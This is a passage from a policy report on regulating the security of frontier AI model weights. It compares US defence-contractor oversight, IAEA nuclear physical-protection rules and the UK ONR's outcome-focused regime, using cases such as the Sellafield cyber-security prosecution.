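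DCSA could test the claim at little cost. Since it can't reach every company on time, it could take a few hundred similar low-risk facilities and randomly choose which to review this year and which next year. Comparing the two groups would show how many vulnerabilities a year's delay adds, but not how many thefts it allows. Some of the most serious known thefts from defence contractors involved information that DCSA's reviews do not cover.

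### Thefts of unclassified secrets

In January and February 2018, hackers broke into the computers of a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* reported that they took 614 gigabytes of material, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile, sensor data, information about submarines' cryptographic systems and the submarine development unit's electronic warfare library. Investigators blamed China's Ministry of State Security.

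The material was on the contractor's unclassified network, so the NISP's rule that the government must approve classified computer systems did not apply. American officials told the Post that the material would count as classified once combined. They did not name the contractor, so outsiders can't check whether it held a facility clearance or when DCSA's predecessor had last reviewed it.

According to DW, the Navy pointed to a different rule, which requires contractors to notify the government when a cyber incident affects networks that hold "controlled unclassified information", the government's term for sensitive material that isn't classified. Notification helps the government limit the damage, but only after the data has been stolen.

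An earlier theft involved Boeing, one of the largest cleared contractors. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, admitted conspiring from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into the networks of American defence companies. The scheme targeted plans for the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, according to Capital FM's *Chinese national admits hacking US defense firms* (2016). Segal, a cyber policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that two hackers Su directed took some 630,000 files from Boeing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*, Chinese military officers took part in the conspiracy, and Su was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

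Prosecutors described the stolen data as sensitive and export-controlled. Export-controlled files are not always classified, and the NISP's rules do not protect unclassified ones. The Post also lists earlier Chinese thefts of designs for the F-35, the Patriot and THAAD missile defence systems, and a class of Navy ship.

The case most similar to a theft of model weights involved an insider. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole at least eight components of hacking software over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, but that charge does not establish whether any of the software was classified. If none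 of it was, the NISPOM gave DCSA no authority to ask who could copy it, even though it was plainly useful to a hostile state.

These cases show that a contractor can follow the rules for classified information and still lose things that matter a great deal to national security. They do not show that DCSA's reviews fail, because the reviews largely concern information other than what was stolen. They also don't show that classified networks are secure, because a government may keep a theft of classified data secret or never discover it. Strict protection of classified networks may have pushed thieves towards easier targets, or thieves may have robbed both classified and unclassified networks while the public heard mainly about the unclassified ones.

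### Where to draw the boundary

No security regime can guard everything equally well. The NISP covers only information that officials have classified, which makes strict rules practical. Other information gets weaker protection, even though a foreign state may want it just as much.

Each of the roughly 480 data spills took classified information across the boundary and onto an unclassified system, the kind the hackers reached in 2018. Staff can also connect to classified networks from outside company buildings. At a meeting of NISPPAC (2026), the programme's advisory committee of officials and contractors, an industry member said that contractors increasingly use portable kits to reach the Defense Department's Secret network from home. He considered this a security risk and asked for a way for them to use the kits inside company buildings instead.

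The Navy case is especially relevant to AI developers because each stolen file was unclassified and only the collection was secret. A large model runs on many chips, so developers split its weights into pieces and store them on many machines. One piece is of little use to a thief, but a thief who collected every piece would have the whole model. If a rule protected only "the complete weight file", a developer could comply while leaving every piece exposed.

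The example developer's weight file takes up 2 terabytes, about three times what the hackers took from the Navy's contractor in two months. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, with some loss of quality. A version compressed to a quarter of the original size would take up 500 gigabytes, less than the hackers took.

The rule for weights should therefore cover any collection of files from which someone could rebuild a usable model, and every machine and account that can reach those files without passing another barrier. At the example developer, that would include the backup system and the server that grants permissions. It would also extend beyond the three data centres to the laptops of the 200 people who can read the weights.

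If the inspection boundary included all 3,000 employees' laptops, inspectors would have less time for the servers, and most employees would have to follow rules that do little to protect the weights. The developer can keep the boundary small by letting the 200 employees who use the weights do so only through a guarded machine that blocks downloads. Their laptops would then no longer give a thief a direct route to the file. An inspector could test the block by asking an engineer to try to copy a harmless file of the same size.

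Inspectors should also be able to look outside the boundary for things that belong inside it. Otherwise they could check only the places where the developer's records show weights, and the copy most likely to be stolen is one that the developer has forgotten to record.

### How many inspectors would AI developers need?

DCSA has one field employee for every 38 facilities, but that average includes many tiny companies. One reviewer can inspect a small facility with no classified material in a day, while a large facility may need several specialists for much longer. Counting each AI developer as one facility would therefore greatly understate the number of inspectors needed, since the ratio implies that one inspector could cover ten developers with time to spare.

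A better estimate is based on the work required. It assumes that each developer resembles the example developer, with a headquarters and three data centres, and finishes three important models a year. The times in the table are also assumptions.

| Task at each developer | People and time | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Full yearly review, with preparation and report** | Six people for eight weeks | 48 |
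| **Check of access and copies after each new model** | Two people for two weeks, three times | 12 |
| **Unannounced visit** | Four people for one week | 4 |
| **Following up faults and reading reports** | One person for half the year | 22 |
| **Total** | | **86** |

If an inspector can spend 30 weeks a year on these tasks, after training, leave and administration, each developer needs about three inspectors. Five developers would need about 14 and ten about 29. With one manager or analyst for every three inspectors, the inspectorate would have roughly 20 to 40 staff. If the yearly review took twice as long, ten developers would need about 60. Separate inspections of cloud companies would add more.

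Even 60 people would be a small agency. DCSA spends about $340,000 a year for each member of its industrial security staff, so 40 people would cost about $14 million. An AI inspectorate could visit every developer every year, which DCSA has not managed with its 12,500 facilities.

Recruiting qualified inspectors would be harder than paying them. An inspector must understand how a developer splits weights across thousands of chips, which accounts can override a permission and whether a limit on outgoing data works, and must also think like a foreign intelligence officer. Few people have run such systems, because few companies have built them, and the best candidates probably work for the developers they would inspect. Those companies can pay far more than the government, and they are already hiring counterintelligence staff.

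Conflicts of interest and the citizenship rule for clearances would further shrink the pool of possible inspectors. Someone who leaves a developer to become an inspector may still own its shares or hope to return. She could sell the shares and not inspect her former employer, but with only five to ten developers to inspect, each one she had to avoid would take away a good part of her work.

DCSA could lend experienced reviewers to interview staff and trace how people handle the weights. Sparing computer specialists would be harder, since it asked for 164 more in 2023 and did not get them. The inspectorate could borrow engineers from intelligence agencies and national laboratories for a year or two at a time, and train its own staff alongside them. It should start hiring well before the first inspection is due. In a team of 20, only two or three people may understand a particular kind of chip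 or network, and a developer could hire all of them in a month.

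## What IAEA guidance asks of states, and who checks

IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material, whereas DCSA's reviewers examine how contractors guard their secrets. The IAEA inspectors measure the material and compare it with the state's records, so a site with a broken alarm could pass as long as none of its plutonium was missing.

Safeguards are meant to detect wrongdoing by the government, whereas physical protection is the government's responsibility to keep out thieves and saboteurs. Weight security is closer to physical protection, because the main fear is that an outsider or a disloyal employee will steal the weights. An "IAEA for AI" that inspected developers' defences would therefore need a power that the IAEA does not have over nuclear sites.

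### The treaty

The main treaty on physical protection is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which took effect in 1987. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, 163 states have ratified it. The original Convention requires states to protect international shipments of nuclear material, make its theft a crime and help each other recover it if it is stolen. It contains little about how a state must guard material at home.

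On 8 July 2005, states adopted an amendment that filled that gap, but it did not take effect until 8 May 2016, according to IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). It took almost 11 years because two thirds of the Convention's parties had to ratify it first. OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties to the amendment, which leaves about 25 parties to the Convention that have not accepted the duty to protect their domestic sites.

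Under the amended text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". Each party must pass laws against theft and sabotage, name an authority to enforce them, and apply 12 principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One principle is that the state should inspect its nuclear sites and be able to impose effective sanctions. The state's own officials thus carry out the inspections of physical protection that the treaty provides for.

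No international body inspects the state in turn. A party must tell the IAEA which laws implement the treaty, but it may withhold information if disclosing it would endanger its security. The IAEA reports that the parties to the Amendment held their first conference in Vienna in 2022. The next is due in April 2027, according to an IAEA text carried by Energy Jobline (2025). A party that thinks another has broken the treaty can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, unless either state opted out of those procedures when it joined.

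The treaty exempts material and facilities that a state uses for military purposes. A treaty on model weights should not copy this exemption unchanged. Stealing plutonium from a warhead leaves the plutonium at a civilian site safe, but if an army runs a commercial model on its own servers, a thief who copies the army's file has the commercial model too.

### The recommendations

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, gives states more practical detail. The IAEA first published such recommendations in 1972, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025). They are not binding in themselves, but *Developments in the IAEA INFCIRC/225*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that some agreements to supply nuclear material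 to another country make them binding on the buyer. A country that exports AI chips could use its supply agreements to require foreign data centres to protect any weights they store.

Revision 5 still appears to be the current version. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) proposes a sixth revision. The draft was at step 5 of the IAEA's process in early 2026, and member states comment at step 8, according to GRS's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a German page that tracks it.

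The text is now dated. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) criticises its limited treatment of insiders, who took part in nearly every theft or act of sabotage whose details are known. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium expanded surveillance and made wider use of rules that require two or three people to be present.

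NTI wants the recommendations to define what protection should achieve and to leave technical methods to lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster. Rules on model weights would need this division even more, because a developer may replace its best model several times while governments negotiate one revision.

### Who is responsible

The state must give its regulator enough power, expertise, money and staff. It should also keep the regulator effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy, because officials who want the industry to grow may be reluctant to report its failures.

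The United States would face this problem if it asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to inspect weight security. The center already tests unreleased models, so it has some of the right staff. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. An inspector there could come under pressure to pass a developer whose products the department was helping to sell abroad.

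The operator, as licence holder, has prime responsibility for security. Even after the regulator approves a fence, the operator must still check it for holes. At the example developer's rented data centre, the landlord controls the doors and the developer controls the accounts. A rule on weights would have to specify who is responsible for each, or both could assume that the other had checked the technicians' access.

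### Categories I to III

Guarding every gram of uranium like a bomb's core would be wasteful. States therefore use a graded approach, in which the strength of protection depends on the threat, the nature of the material, how attractive it is to a thief and how much harm could follow. For theft, the approach relies on a table of three categories. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* contains the version in American export rules. The main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor are:

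| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium** | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
| **Uranium-233** | 2 kg or more | Less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
| **Highly enriched uranium** (20% uranium-235 or more) | 5 kg or more | Less than 5 kg, more than 1 kg | 1 kg or less, more than 15 g |
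| **Uranium enriched to 10–20%** | None | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg, more than 1 kg |
| **Uranium enriched above natural, below 10%** | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent is never Category I in this table, whatever the quantity, because a thief would have to enrich it further to make a practical bomb. The Category I threshold for plutonium is deliberately low, at a third of the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

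The Convention requires increasing protection from Category III to Category I for material stored during international transport. Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, only people whose trustworthiness has been checked may enter, and guards must be in close contact with response forces.

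Used fuel can drop one category while it is radioactive enough to give an unshielded person a metre away more than 1 gray an hour, which could kill a thief within a few hours. It returns to its original category when the radiation falls below that level.

### The attacker, the layers and the test

Because a guard force cannot prepare for every conceivable attack, the state writes a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's defences must be able to defeat. It may cover how many attackers there are, their weapons and tools, what they know about the site and whether an employee is helping them. Revision 5 recommends a design basis threat for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. For lesser dangers, the state can use a more general threat assessment.

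The operator then builds several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. The layers should include people and procedures as well as walls and alarms, and an attacker should have to defeat each one separately. A developer might have an approved list of users, a limit on downloads and an alarm for unusual transfers. If one administrator can change the list, lift the limit and silence the alarm, a thief who steals that administrator's password can defeat all three.

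Alarms and barriers must also give guards enough time to respond: the alarm has to sound early enough, and the vault door has to delay the thieves long enough, for guards to arrive before they leave. Suppose the example developer needs 30 minutes to notice an unauthorised transfer and another hour to cut the connection. At one gigabit per second, the thief would have 675 gigabytes by then. That is a third of the full weight file, but more than the entire file if it were compressed to 500 gigabytes. If the hardware capped the flow at a thousandth of that speed, the thief would have less than 1 gigabyte.

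Revision 5 also recommends regularly evaluating the defences, including with performance tests, in which staff operate the equipment and respond to simulated events. These tests can include mock armed attacks at the most sensitive sites. The developer could test its alarm by sending out a harmless 2-terabyte file without warning the security team, and measuring how much gets out before someone stops the transfer.

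### Missions by invitation

The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) is the nearest thing to an international check on physical security at nuclear sites. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* describes it as a "voluntary advisory service". A government invites a team of foreign experts, who study its laws, interview officials and operators, and visit sites. They compare what they find with the Convention and the IAEA's guidance.

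The missions are short. A team of eight spent 12 days in Bangladesh, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An inspector from the UK's ONR led it, and the other members came from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia, the United States and the IAEA. They reviewed the country's rules, transport arrangements and computer security, and visited the Rooppur nuclear power plant, which was still under construction. Eight people for 12 days is about 14 person-weeks, not counting preparation, compared with the 48 estimated earlier for the yearly review of a single AI developer.

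A mission can cover up to five subjects: the national regime, nuclear facilities, transport, other radioactive material, and information and computer security. The team gives the government a confidential report with its recommendations. The government decides whether to publish any of it, as Canada did after its 2015 mission, and whether to invite a follow-up. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Switzerland had its first mission in 2018 and later asked for a follow-up, which covered all five subjects.

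By 2023 the IAEA had carried out 100 missions in 60 countries. NTI's 2026 paper puts the total at "more than 100". An older IAEA count, made about 25 years after the service began, lists 96 missions, of which 22 were follow-ups. For most of the other 74, then, no team had returned to see whether the government had acted on its advice. Some of those missions were probably too recent for a follow-up, and governments can fix problems without one.

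A government that knows its sites are poorly guarded can choose not to invite a team, or invite one and ignore its advice without penalty. The public usually can't tell how many faults a mission found. The IAEA has drawn a list of 100 good practices from the first 100 missions, which is useful to other countries but doesn't show how well the hosts protect their material.

Defenders of the service reply that confidentiality encourages candour. They argue that a government that expected its weaknesses to be published would show the team its best site, or never invite it. A published list of broken cameras would also help thieves. This is a persuasive case for keeping the details confidential, and the continued demand for missions suggests that governments find them useful. But governments might also keep inviting teams because the missions are comfortable, and no public evidence shows how frank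 the hosts are.

The case for keeping totals secret is much weaker. A government could publish how many recommendations it received and how many a follow-up team judged complete, without describing specific weaknesses. That would give officials a reason to finish the work and reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

An IPPAS report also goes to a government that can order its operators to fix the faults. If a similar team visited the example developer and reported only to its chief executive, nobody who received the report could compel the company to act. Advisory missions therefore make more sense as an addition to a national inspectorate than as a substitute for one. Choosing the experts would also be harder. Bangladesh accepted both a Russian and an American on its team, but an American developer would be unlikely to show its defences to an expert from a state it suspected of trying to steal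 its weights.

### What would a category table for models measure?

A nuclear operator can find the category of its material by weighing and analysing it, but no such measurement exists for model weights. File size is a poor guide, because a small new model can outperform a large old one.

One candidate is the amount of computation used in training. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they could have the right security measures in place from the first day. But developers keep getting more ability from the same computation, and a model trained with little computation to imitate a better one can gain much of its ability. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

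Another is what a thief could do with the model. This is closer to the purpose of the nuclear table, in which plutonium ranks high because of what someone could build with it. The testers would have to remove the model's safety training and try to improve its dangerous skills, since a thief could do both. The best approach is probably to use computation to set a provisional category, and then adjust it after testing. A table might look like this:

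| Category | What a thief could do with the model | Example of extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Carry out attacks that could kill many people or disable vital services, which no public model makes possible | About 20 vetted people with access, two-person approval, and a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| **II** | Gain a clear military or commercial advantage over users of public models | Named users, guarded machines and alarms on large transfers |
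| **III** | Do little that a public model does not already allow | Ordinary commercial security |

When testers disagree about which category a model belongs in, the regulator should start with the higher one, because it can relax protection later but cannot recover a stolen file.

Models would also move down the table much faster than nuclear material does. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but a model may become unremarkable within a year or two, once developers have published better ones. An inspectorate that never downgraded old models would waste time guarding ones that nobody wanted. A model's category should depend on the best weights available to the public, and the regulator should review it whenever a developer releases a strong open-weight model.

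The allowance for radioactive fuel suggests a similar one for encrypted backups of the weights. An encrypted copy is of little use to a thief without the key, so a backup could drop one category as long as the key is secure. It would return to its old category if the key leaked, just as fuel does when its radiation fades. The servers that run the model would not qualify, because they need to decrypt the weights to use them.

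### Who would describe the thief?

The people who know most about foreign hackers work for intelligence agencies, and much of what they know is classified. A regulator could turn that knowledge into a design basis threat for model weights, as nuclear regulators do for attacks on reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers and gives operators the sensitive details separately.

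Companies will want to influence the document, because each ability it adds to the assumed attacker costs them money to defend against. GAO found in 2006 that the commission's staff, while revising the commission's own design basis threat, had dropped some weapons from a draft after the nuclear industry objected. This created the appearance that staff were choosing threats by what companies could afford to defend against. Developers should be able to say what a defence would cost and how long it would take to build, but the intelligence agencies should decide what the attackers can do. The regulator should record in writing any threat it leaves out and why.

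A more serious difficulty with the nuclear model is that American rules do not require a reactor's operator to defend it against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The operator prepares for terrorists and criminals, and the armed forces deal with hostile states. NTI now argues that nuclear security must take more account of threats from states, partly because of attacks on nuclear plants in wartime. For weights, foreign states are the attackers that matter most. Soldiers can respond when an army approaches a reactor, but a foreign intelligence service can enter a developer's network unnoticed, and the developer's own defences may be the only thing to stop it.

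Cleared employees could read a classified version, but classification would ordinarily exclude engineers who are not American citizens and the staff of a landlord abroad. If only three people at a company may read the threat description, they will have to tell colleagues what to build without explaining why.

Most engineers could work from an unclassified version, because they need to know what the attacker can do, not how the government found out. It might include the assumptions that the attacker has bribed one person who can read the weights, knows of an unreported software flaw, and can wait a year. An inspector could ask the example developer how its defences would cope with each of these. RAND's five security levels would be a reasonable public starting point.

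The classified version could then be short, covering matters such as which suppliers a foreign service has infiltrated. It should also state which attacks the developer does not have to defeat alone and what the government will do about them, such as warning the developer when an agency sees a foreign service preparing to break in.

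## Outcome-focused security regulation in the United Kingdom

Once a government has described the attackers, it must decide how closely to instruct operators on stopping them. A regulator can prescribe specific measures, such as the height of a fence, or it can set the required outcome and have operators choose and justify their own measures. In March 2017 ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, moved from the prescriptive approach to the outcome-focused one. ONR calls its framework the world's first outcome-focused framework for nuclear security.

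### Why ONR changed its rules

Until 2017, companies followed the National Objectives, Requirements and Model Standards, which specified arrangements for sites, staff, information and transport. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (current edition 2022) replaced them and is guidance for inspectors on how to judge a company's security.

ONR said the change was possible because companies had become much better at managing security since formal regulation began under rules made in 2003. It wanted to make clear that dutyholders, the organisations with legal duties, are responsible for security. It also expected flexible rules to work better as threats changed, especially in cyber security. ONR already regulated nuclear safety in this way.

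Cost was another reason. According to RPC's *New internal guidance* (2017), an opinion from the committee that checks official estimates of what regulation costs business, the change could affect 299 businesses. They would spend an estimated £210,000 on reading the new guidance and £680,000 on updating their plans. ONR assumed they would save money by finding cheaper ways to meet the same requirements, but did not estimate how much.

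Although the regime was flexible, companies still had a lot of guidance to read, as its 32 guides for inspectors ran to 526 pages. Parts of the regime also remained prescriptive. For example, companies must follow the Cabinet Office's minimum standards when they vet their staff.

### A plan that binds the company

The principles are guidance, and their legal force comes from the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003. Regulation 4 requires each civil nuclear site to have an ONR-approved security plan at all times, and Regulation 7 requires the site to comply with it. A company therefore writes many of its own rules but commits an offence if it breaks them after ONR has approved them.

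ONR judges the plan against ten fundamental principles. Five concern the conditions for good security: leadership, organisational culture, human performance, the supply chain, and reliability. The other five concern daily operations: physical protection, cyber security, workforce trustworthiness, policing and guarding, and emergency response.

The required outcome depends on what the company holds. The company assigns its site one category for theft and another for sabotage, and it ranks its information and computer systems by the harm that compromising them would cause. Each category has a corresponding outcome, but ONR leaves the outcomes out of the public edition of its principles because they are sensitive, so the public cannot tell exactly what level of protection the principles are meant to produce.

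The company makes a security case to show that it will achieve the outcome. The case consists of claims about what the defences achieve, arguments for those claims, and evidence supporting the arguments. ONR expects the company to point out where its case is uncertain or optimistic. An ONR inspector may have to judge whether an argument is good, whereas a DCSA reviewer who finds that a safe check was missed can look up the requirement in the NISPOM.

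### One claim, from outcome to judgement

Suppose a reactor operator claims that it will detect an intruder in its network before the intruder reaches sensitive data. The details in the table are invented.

| Step | What the operator presents |
|---|---|
| **Outcome** | An attacker of the ability described by the government does not obtain the data |
| **Claim** | "We will find and cut off an intruder within two hours, before he reaches the data." |
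| **Argument** | The data is on a separate network with one gateway. A skilled intruder needs at least eight hours to get through it. Sensors raise an alarm within 20 minutes, and staff watch for alarms day and night. |
| **Evidence** | In two test attacks last year, staff cut off the testers after 50 and 95 minutes |

The inspector should first ask how the eight-hour figure was reached. ONR accepts expert opinion as evidence, but an expert who designed the gateway may overestimate it. The inspector could ask for the testers' account of how far they got and what slowed them down.

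She should also ask when the tests took place and whether the staff on duty knew about them. For work that is hard to analyse on paper, such as searching visitors, ONR accepts performance tests if the sample is large enough and covers the range of operating conditions. Two tests on weekday afternoons, for example, would provide little evidence of how well staff search visitors on a Sunday night.

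The argument has a larger gap, because an employee with a valid login does not need to break through the gateway. IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* reports that, according to lawyers in court, a subcontractor at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, emailed himself 4,000 documents in April 2022 without the transfer being flagged. Thirteen of the documents were classified "official sensitive". Data could still leave this way even if the reactor operator's claim about intruders is true.

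The operator could improve its case by changing the design. ONR's *Secure by Design* (2023) tells inspectors to look first for ways to remove a risk, such as holding less dangerous material, and only then for ways to guard against it. The operator could delete data it no longer needs. It could also have the gateway close automatically when an alarm sounds, so the outcome no longer depends on how quickly someone reacts at night.

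If the inspector is broadly satisfied, the operator can commit to the remaining work in a security improvement schedule, which forms part of the approved plan. A commitment to run three night-time tests by 30 September, for example, would then be enforceable. This is useful because the inspector can check whether the operator has completed a task instead of having to judge an argument.

### How inspectors check the plan

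*Nuclear Security Inspections* (2023), ONR's guide for inspectors who visit after it has approved a company's plan, acknowledges that nobody may have assessed some parts of that plan. Inspectors can therefore question the plan itself as well as whether the company follows it.

Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) choose which measures to examine based on the risk, the company's record and recent intelligence. They usually tell the company in advance what they need and whom they want to meet, and often read some of the evidence before they arrive. On site, they may review past faults, unfinished improvements and reported incidents. They may also read the records of incidents that the company decided it did not have to report, which is a good way to check whether it makes those decisions honestly. ONR can also require a site to demonstrate its emergency response in an exercise.

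The leadership principle extends the inspection to the board. ONR's *Security Governance and Leadership* (2025) tells inspectors to ask whether directors receive good information about threats and understand it well enough to act on it. Inspectors also ask whether the company has an internal team, independent of line managers, with enough skill and authority to challenge them. An inspector could ask the same questions of an AI developer whose employees say managers ignored their warnings.

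When an inspector finds a fault, ONR's response can range from persuasion to formal enforcement. The inspector can give advice or record a "regulatory issue" for inspectors to follow up. If a company misses a deadline in its improvement schedule, ONR can hold it to account under the 2003 Regulations. The Regulations also allow for directions and create criminal offences. ONR tries to match its response to the risk, so a company can be prosecuted without going through every earlier step.

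### Sensitive information away from nuclear sites

Companies that design reactor parts or advise on waste may hold sensitive nuclear information in ordinary offices. Regulation 22 requires them to maintain the security arrangements "necessary for the purpose of minimising the risk" of loss, theft or unauthorised access. The regulation also covers equipment and software for enriching uranium.

This duty is the closest British precedent for model weights, because it applies to information held on a company's own computers, far from any reactor. It applies to many companies. Of the 299 businesses in the 2017 estimate, 49 were nuclear sites or approved carriers, and the other 250 presumably held sensitive information.

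These companies do not need ONR's approval for a security plan. They fill in a questionnaire about how much sensitive information each office and computer system holds and how highly the government has classified it. The answers produce a risk level, which determines what evidence of good security the company must supply. The company usually submits this through an online portal, and the organisation that awarded the contract checks the evidence where appropriate. ONR applies only five of the ten principles to these companies: leadership, culture, human performance, cyber security and workforce trustworthiness.

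| Risk level | Maximum frequency of inspection | Does ONR visit the site? |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Once every 2 years | Yes |
| **Moderate** | Once every 3 years | Optional |
| **Low** | Once every 4 years | Optional |
| **Very low** | Once every 5 years | No |

Inspectors can depart from the table, for example after a breach or a merger. ONR adds up the information at all of a company's sites to determine the company's overall risk. A similar rule for weights would stop a developer from reducing its apparent risk by splitting a model across many small systems.

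The timetable would be far too slow for a frontier developer, which could train and retire several models in two years. Remote inspection would also miss undeclared copies of the weights. No customer would check the developer's security, because nobody gives a developer its weights under contract. An inspectorate for weights would do better to combine the scope of Regulation 22 with the approved plan that nuclear sites need.

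### What the 2023 review adds

In July 2022, after a competitive tender, ONR hired the consultancy Templar Executives to review the principles and how well they were working. ONR asked Templar to compare British regulation with practice abroad and to assess whether ONR and the industry had enough skilled people for an outcome-focused regime. Templar also had to consider whether the principles encouraged innovation and whether ONR should simplify them. Companies that ONR regulates contributed to the review.

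Templar delivered its report in 2023. Paul Fyfe, then ONR's director for civil nuclear security and safeguards, said it highlighted "many areas of good practice" and was positive about how ONR had introduced the principles. ONR said it would share the findings with the companies over the following months. In its announcement, ONR listed none of the recommendations and did not say whether Templar thought there were enough skilled inspectors.

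The review is weak evidence that the approach works. ONR commissioned and summarised it, and the companies that contributed had gained flexibility from the change. The tasks ONR listed for the review did not include comparing successful attacks or security test results before and after 2017. The reviewers may have made this comparison anyway, but the public summary supports only the conclusion that they were broadly favourable.

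### The Sellafield prosecution

Sellafield stores plutonium and manages more radioactive waste than any other nuclear site in the world. In June 2024 Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs it, pleaded guilty to three offences under the 2003 Regulations over its management of IT security between 2019 and 2023.

According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024), the company had broken its approved plan in the following ways:

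- By March 2021 it had not arranged the required annual checks of its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, by an approved tester.
- By March 2022 it had not arranged the same checks of its ordinary IT systems.
- By March 2023 it had failed to ensure adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its network.

Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK’s largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the company had told ONR it was doing the annual checks. The court also heard that 75 per cent of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack, according to NucNet. An ONR inspector noted in 2023 that IT operations might take up to 18 months to return to normal after a successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

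In October 2024 the judge fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. He put its culpability at the high end of medium, and took account of its guilty plea and public funding. He attributed the failings to the sector's difficulty in recruiting qualified staff. ITPro's *A “disaster waiting to happen”* reports that the company's barrister accused the prosecution of exaggerating the problems and denied that cost-cutting had caused them.

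The Guardian had reported that groups linked to Russia and China had hacked Sellafield, but the company and the government denied this. The company's lawyers said there had never been a successful cyber attack, according to Computer Weekly. The prosecution argued that Sellafield could not prove this but offered no evidence that an attack had succeeded, according to a report carried by CISO2CISO. The judge therefore sentenced the company on the basis that there was no evidence of actual harm.

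That was fair to the defendant, but it would give AI developers a poor incentive. A developer whose good logs revealed a theft might face a heavier penalty than one with bad logs, which could truthfully say that it knew of no harm. A law on weights should therefore let courts punish a developer for the theft it made possible, and should make missing logs an offence in themselves.

A fine of this size would also matter little to a large developer. Martin converts it to $435,400, which the example developer would earn in about 23 minutes at its revenue of $10 billion a year. Sellafield may have suffered more from the publicity and the criminal conviction than from the fine. ONR said that by the day of the sentence the company had new leadership and more resources, and had improved over the previous year.

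The case was also slow, with the sentence coming three and a half years after the earliest date in the charges. ONR said that people had known about the failings for a considerable time. Better models would probably overtake a frontier model in three and a half years, so punishment would come too late to protect it.

### Flexible rules and fixed ones

Outcome-focused rules suit a technology that changes faster than governments can revise a rulebook. Under them, a developer can adopt a better defence as soon as it can show that the defence works. It also has less excuse for merely completing a list of tasks, because doing so does not prove that it has achieved the required result.

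The drawback is that an inspector has to judge the proof. A new inspector can learn fairly quickly to check whether a test took place, but judging whether it was realistic takes much more experience, and the developer will usually know its own systems better than she does. A weak inspectorate may approve any security case that is well written. Small companies can also struggle, since they may not have anyone who can write a good one. ONR produced a guide for smaller dutyholders, but ONR (2022) lists it as withdrawn pending review.

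Critics also worry that breaches of an outcome rule are hard to prove, since a company and its regulator can disagree about what counts as "adequate". The Sellafield case partly supports this concern. Two of the three charges concerned annual checks, which a company has either arranged or not. The third depended on whether protection was adequate, but Sellafield pleaded guilty, so the court never had to settle a dispute about it.

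The approved plan reduces the problem because ONR can prosecute a company for breaking specific promises in it, but that also gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible. It is almost impossible to break a promise to "monitor the network appropriately", whereas an inspector can easily test whether a company would "cut off an intruder within two hours". Inspectors therefore have the best chance of getting testable promises before approval, when they can refuse a plan that lacks figures and deadlines.

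The history of the change is a reason not to copy it too early for AI. ONR gave companies more freedom after they had spent 14 years under the 2003 Regulations and, in its view, had become much more capable. AI developers have no such record, and no security inspectorate exists for them yet. But a government could not simply prescribe every measure, because the experts RAND consulted disagreed about which ones would stop the strongest attackers.

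A sensible regime could require the measures for RAND's two lowest security levels, since the experts largely agreed on those. For defence against more capable attackers, it could set outcomes instead. Inspectors could enforce the basic rules from the first day while they learned to judge security cases.

### Two rules for the example developer

A government might use either of two rules to stop a thief from copying the example developer's weights over the internet. A checklist rule would require the developer to monitor outgoing traffic from every server that holds weights, keep the logs for a year, and hire an approved firm to test the monitoring annually. An outcome rule would require the developer to stop an attacker with a stated level of ability from taking enough of the weights to build a usable model.

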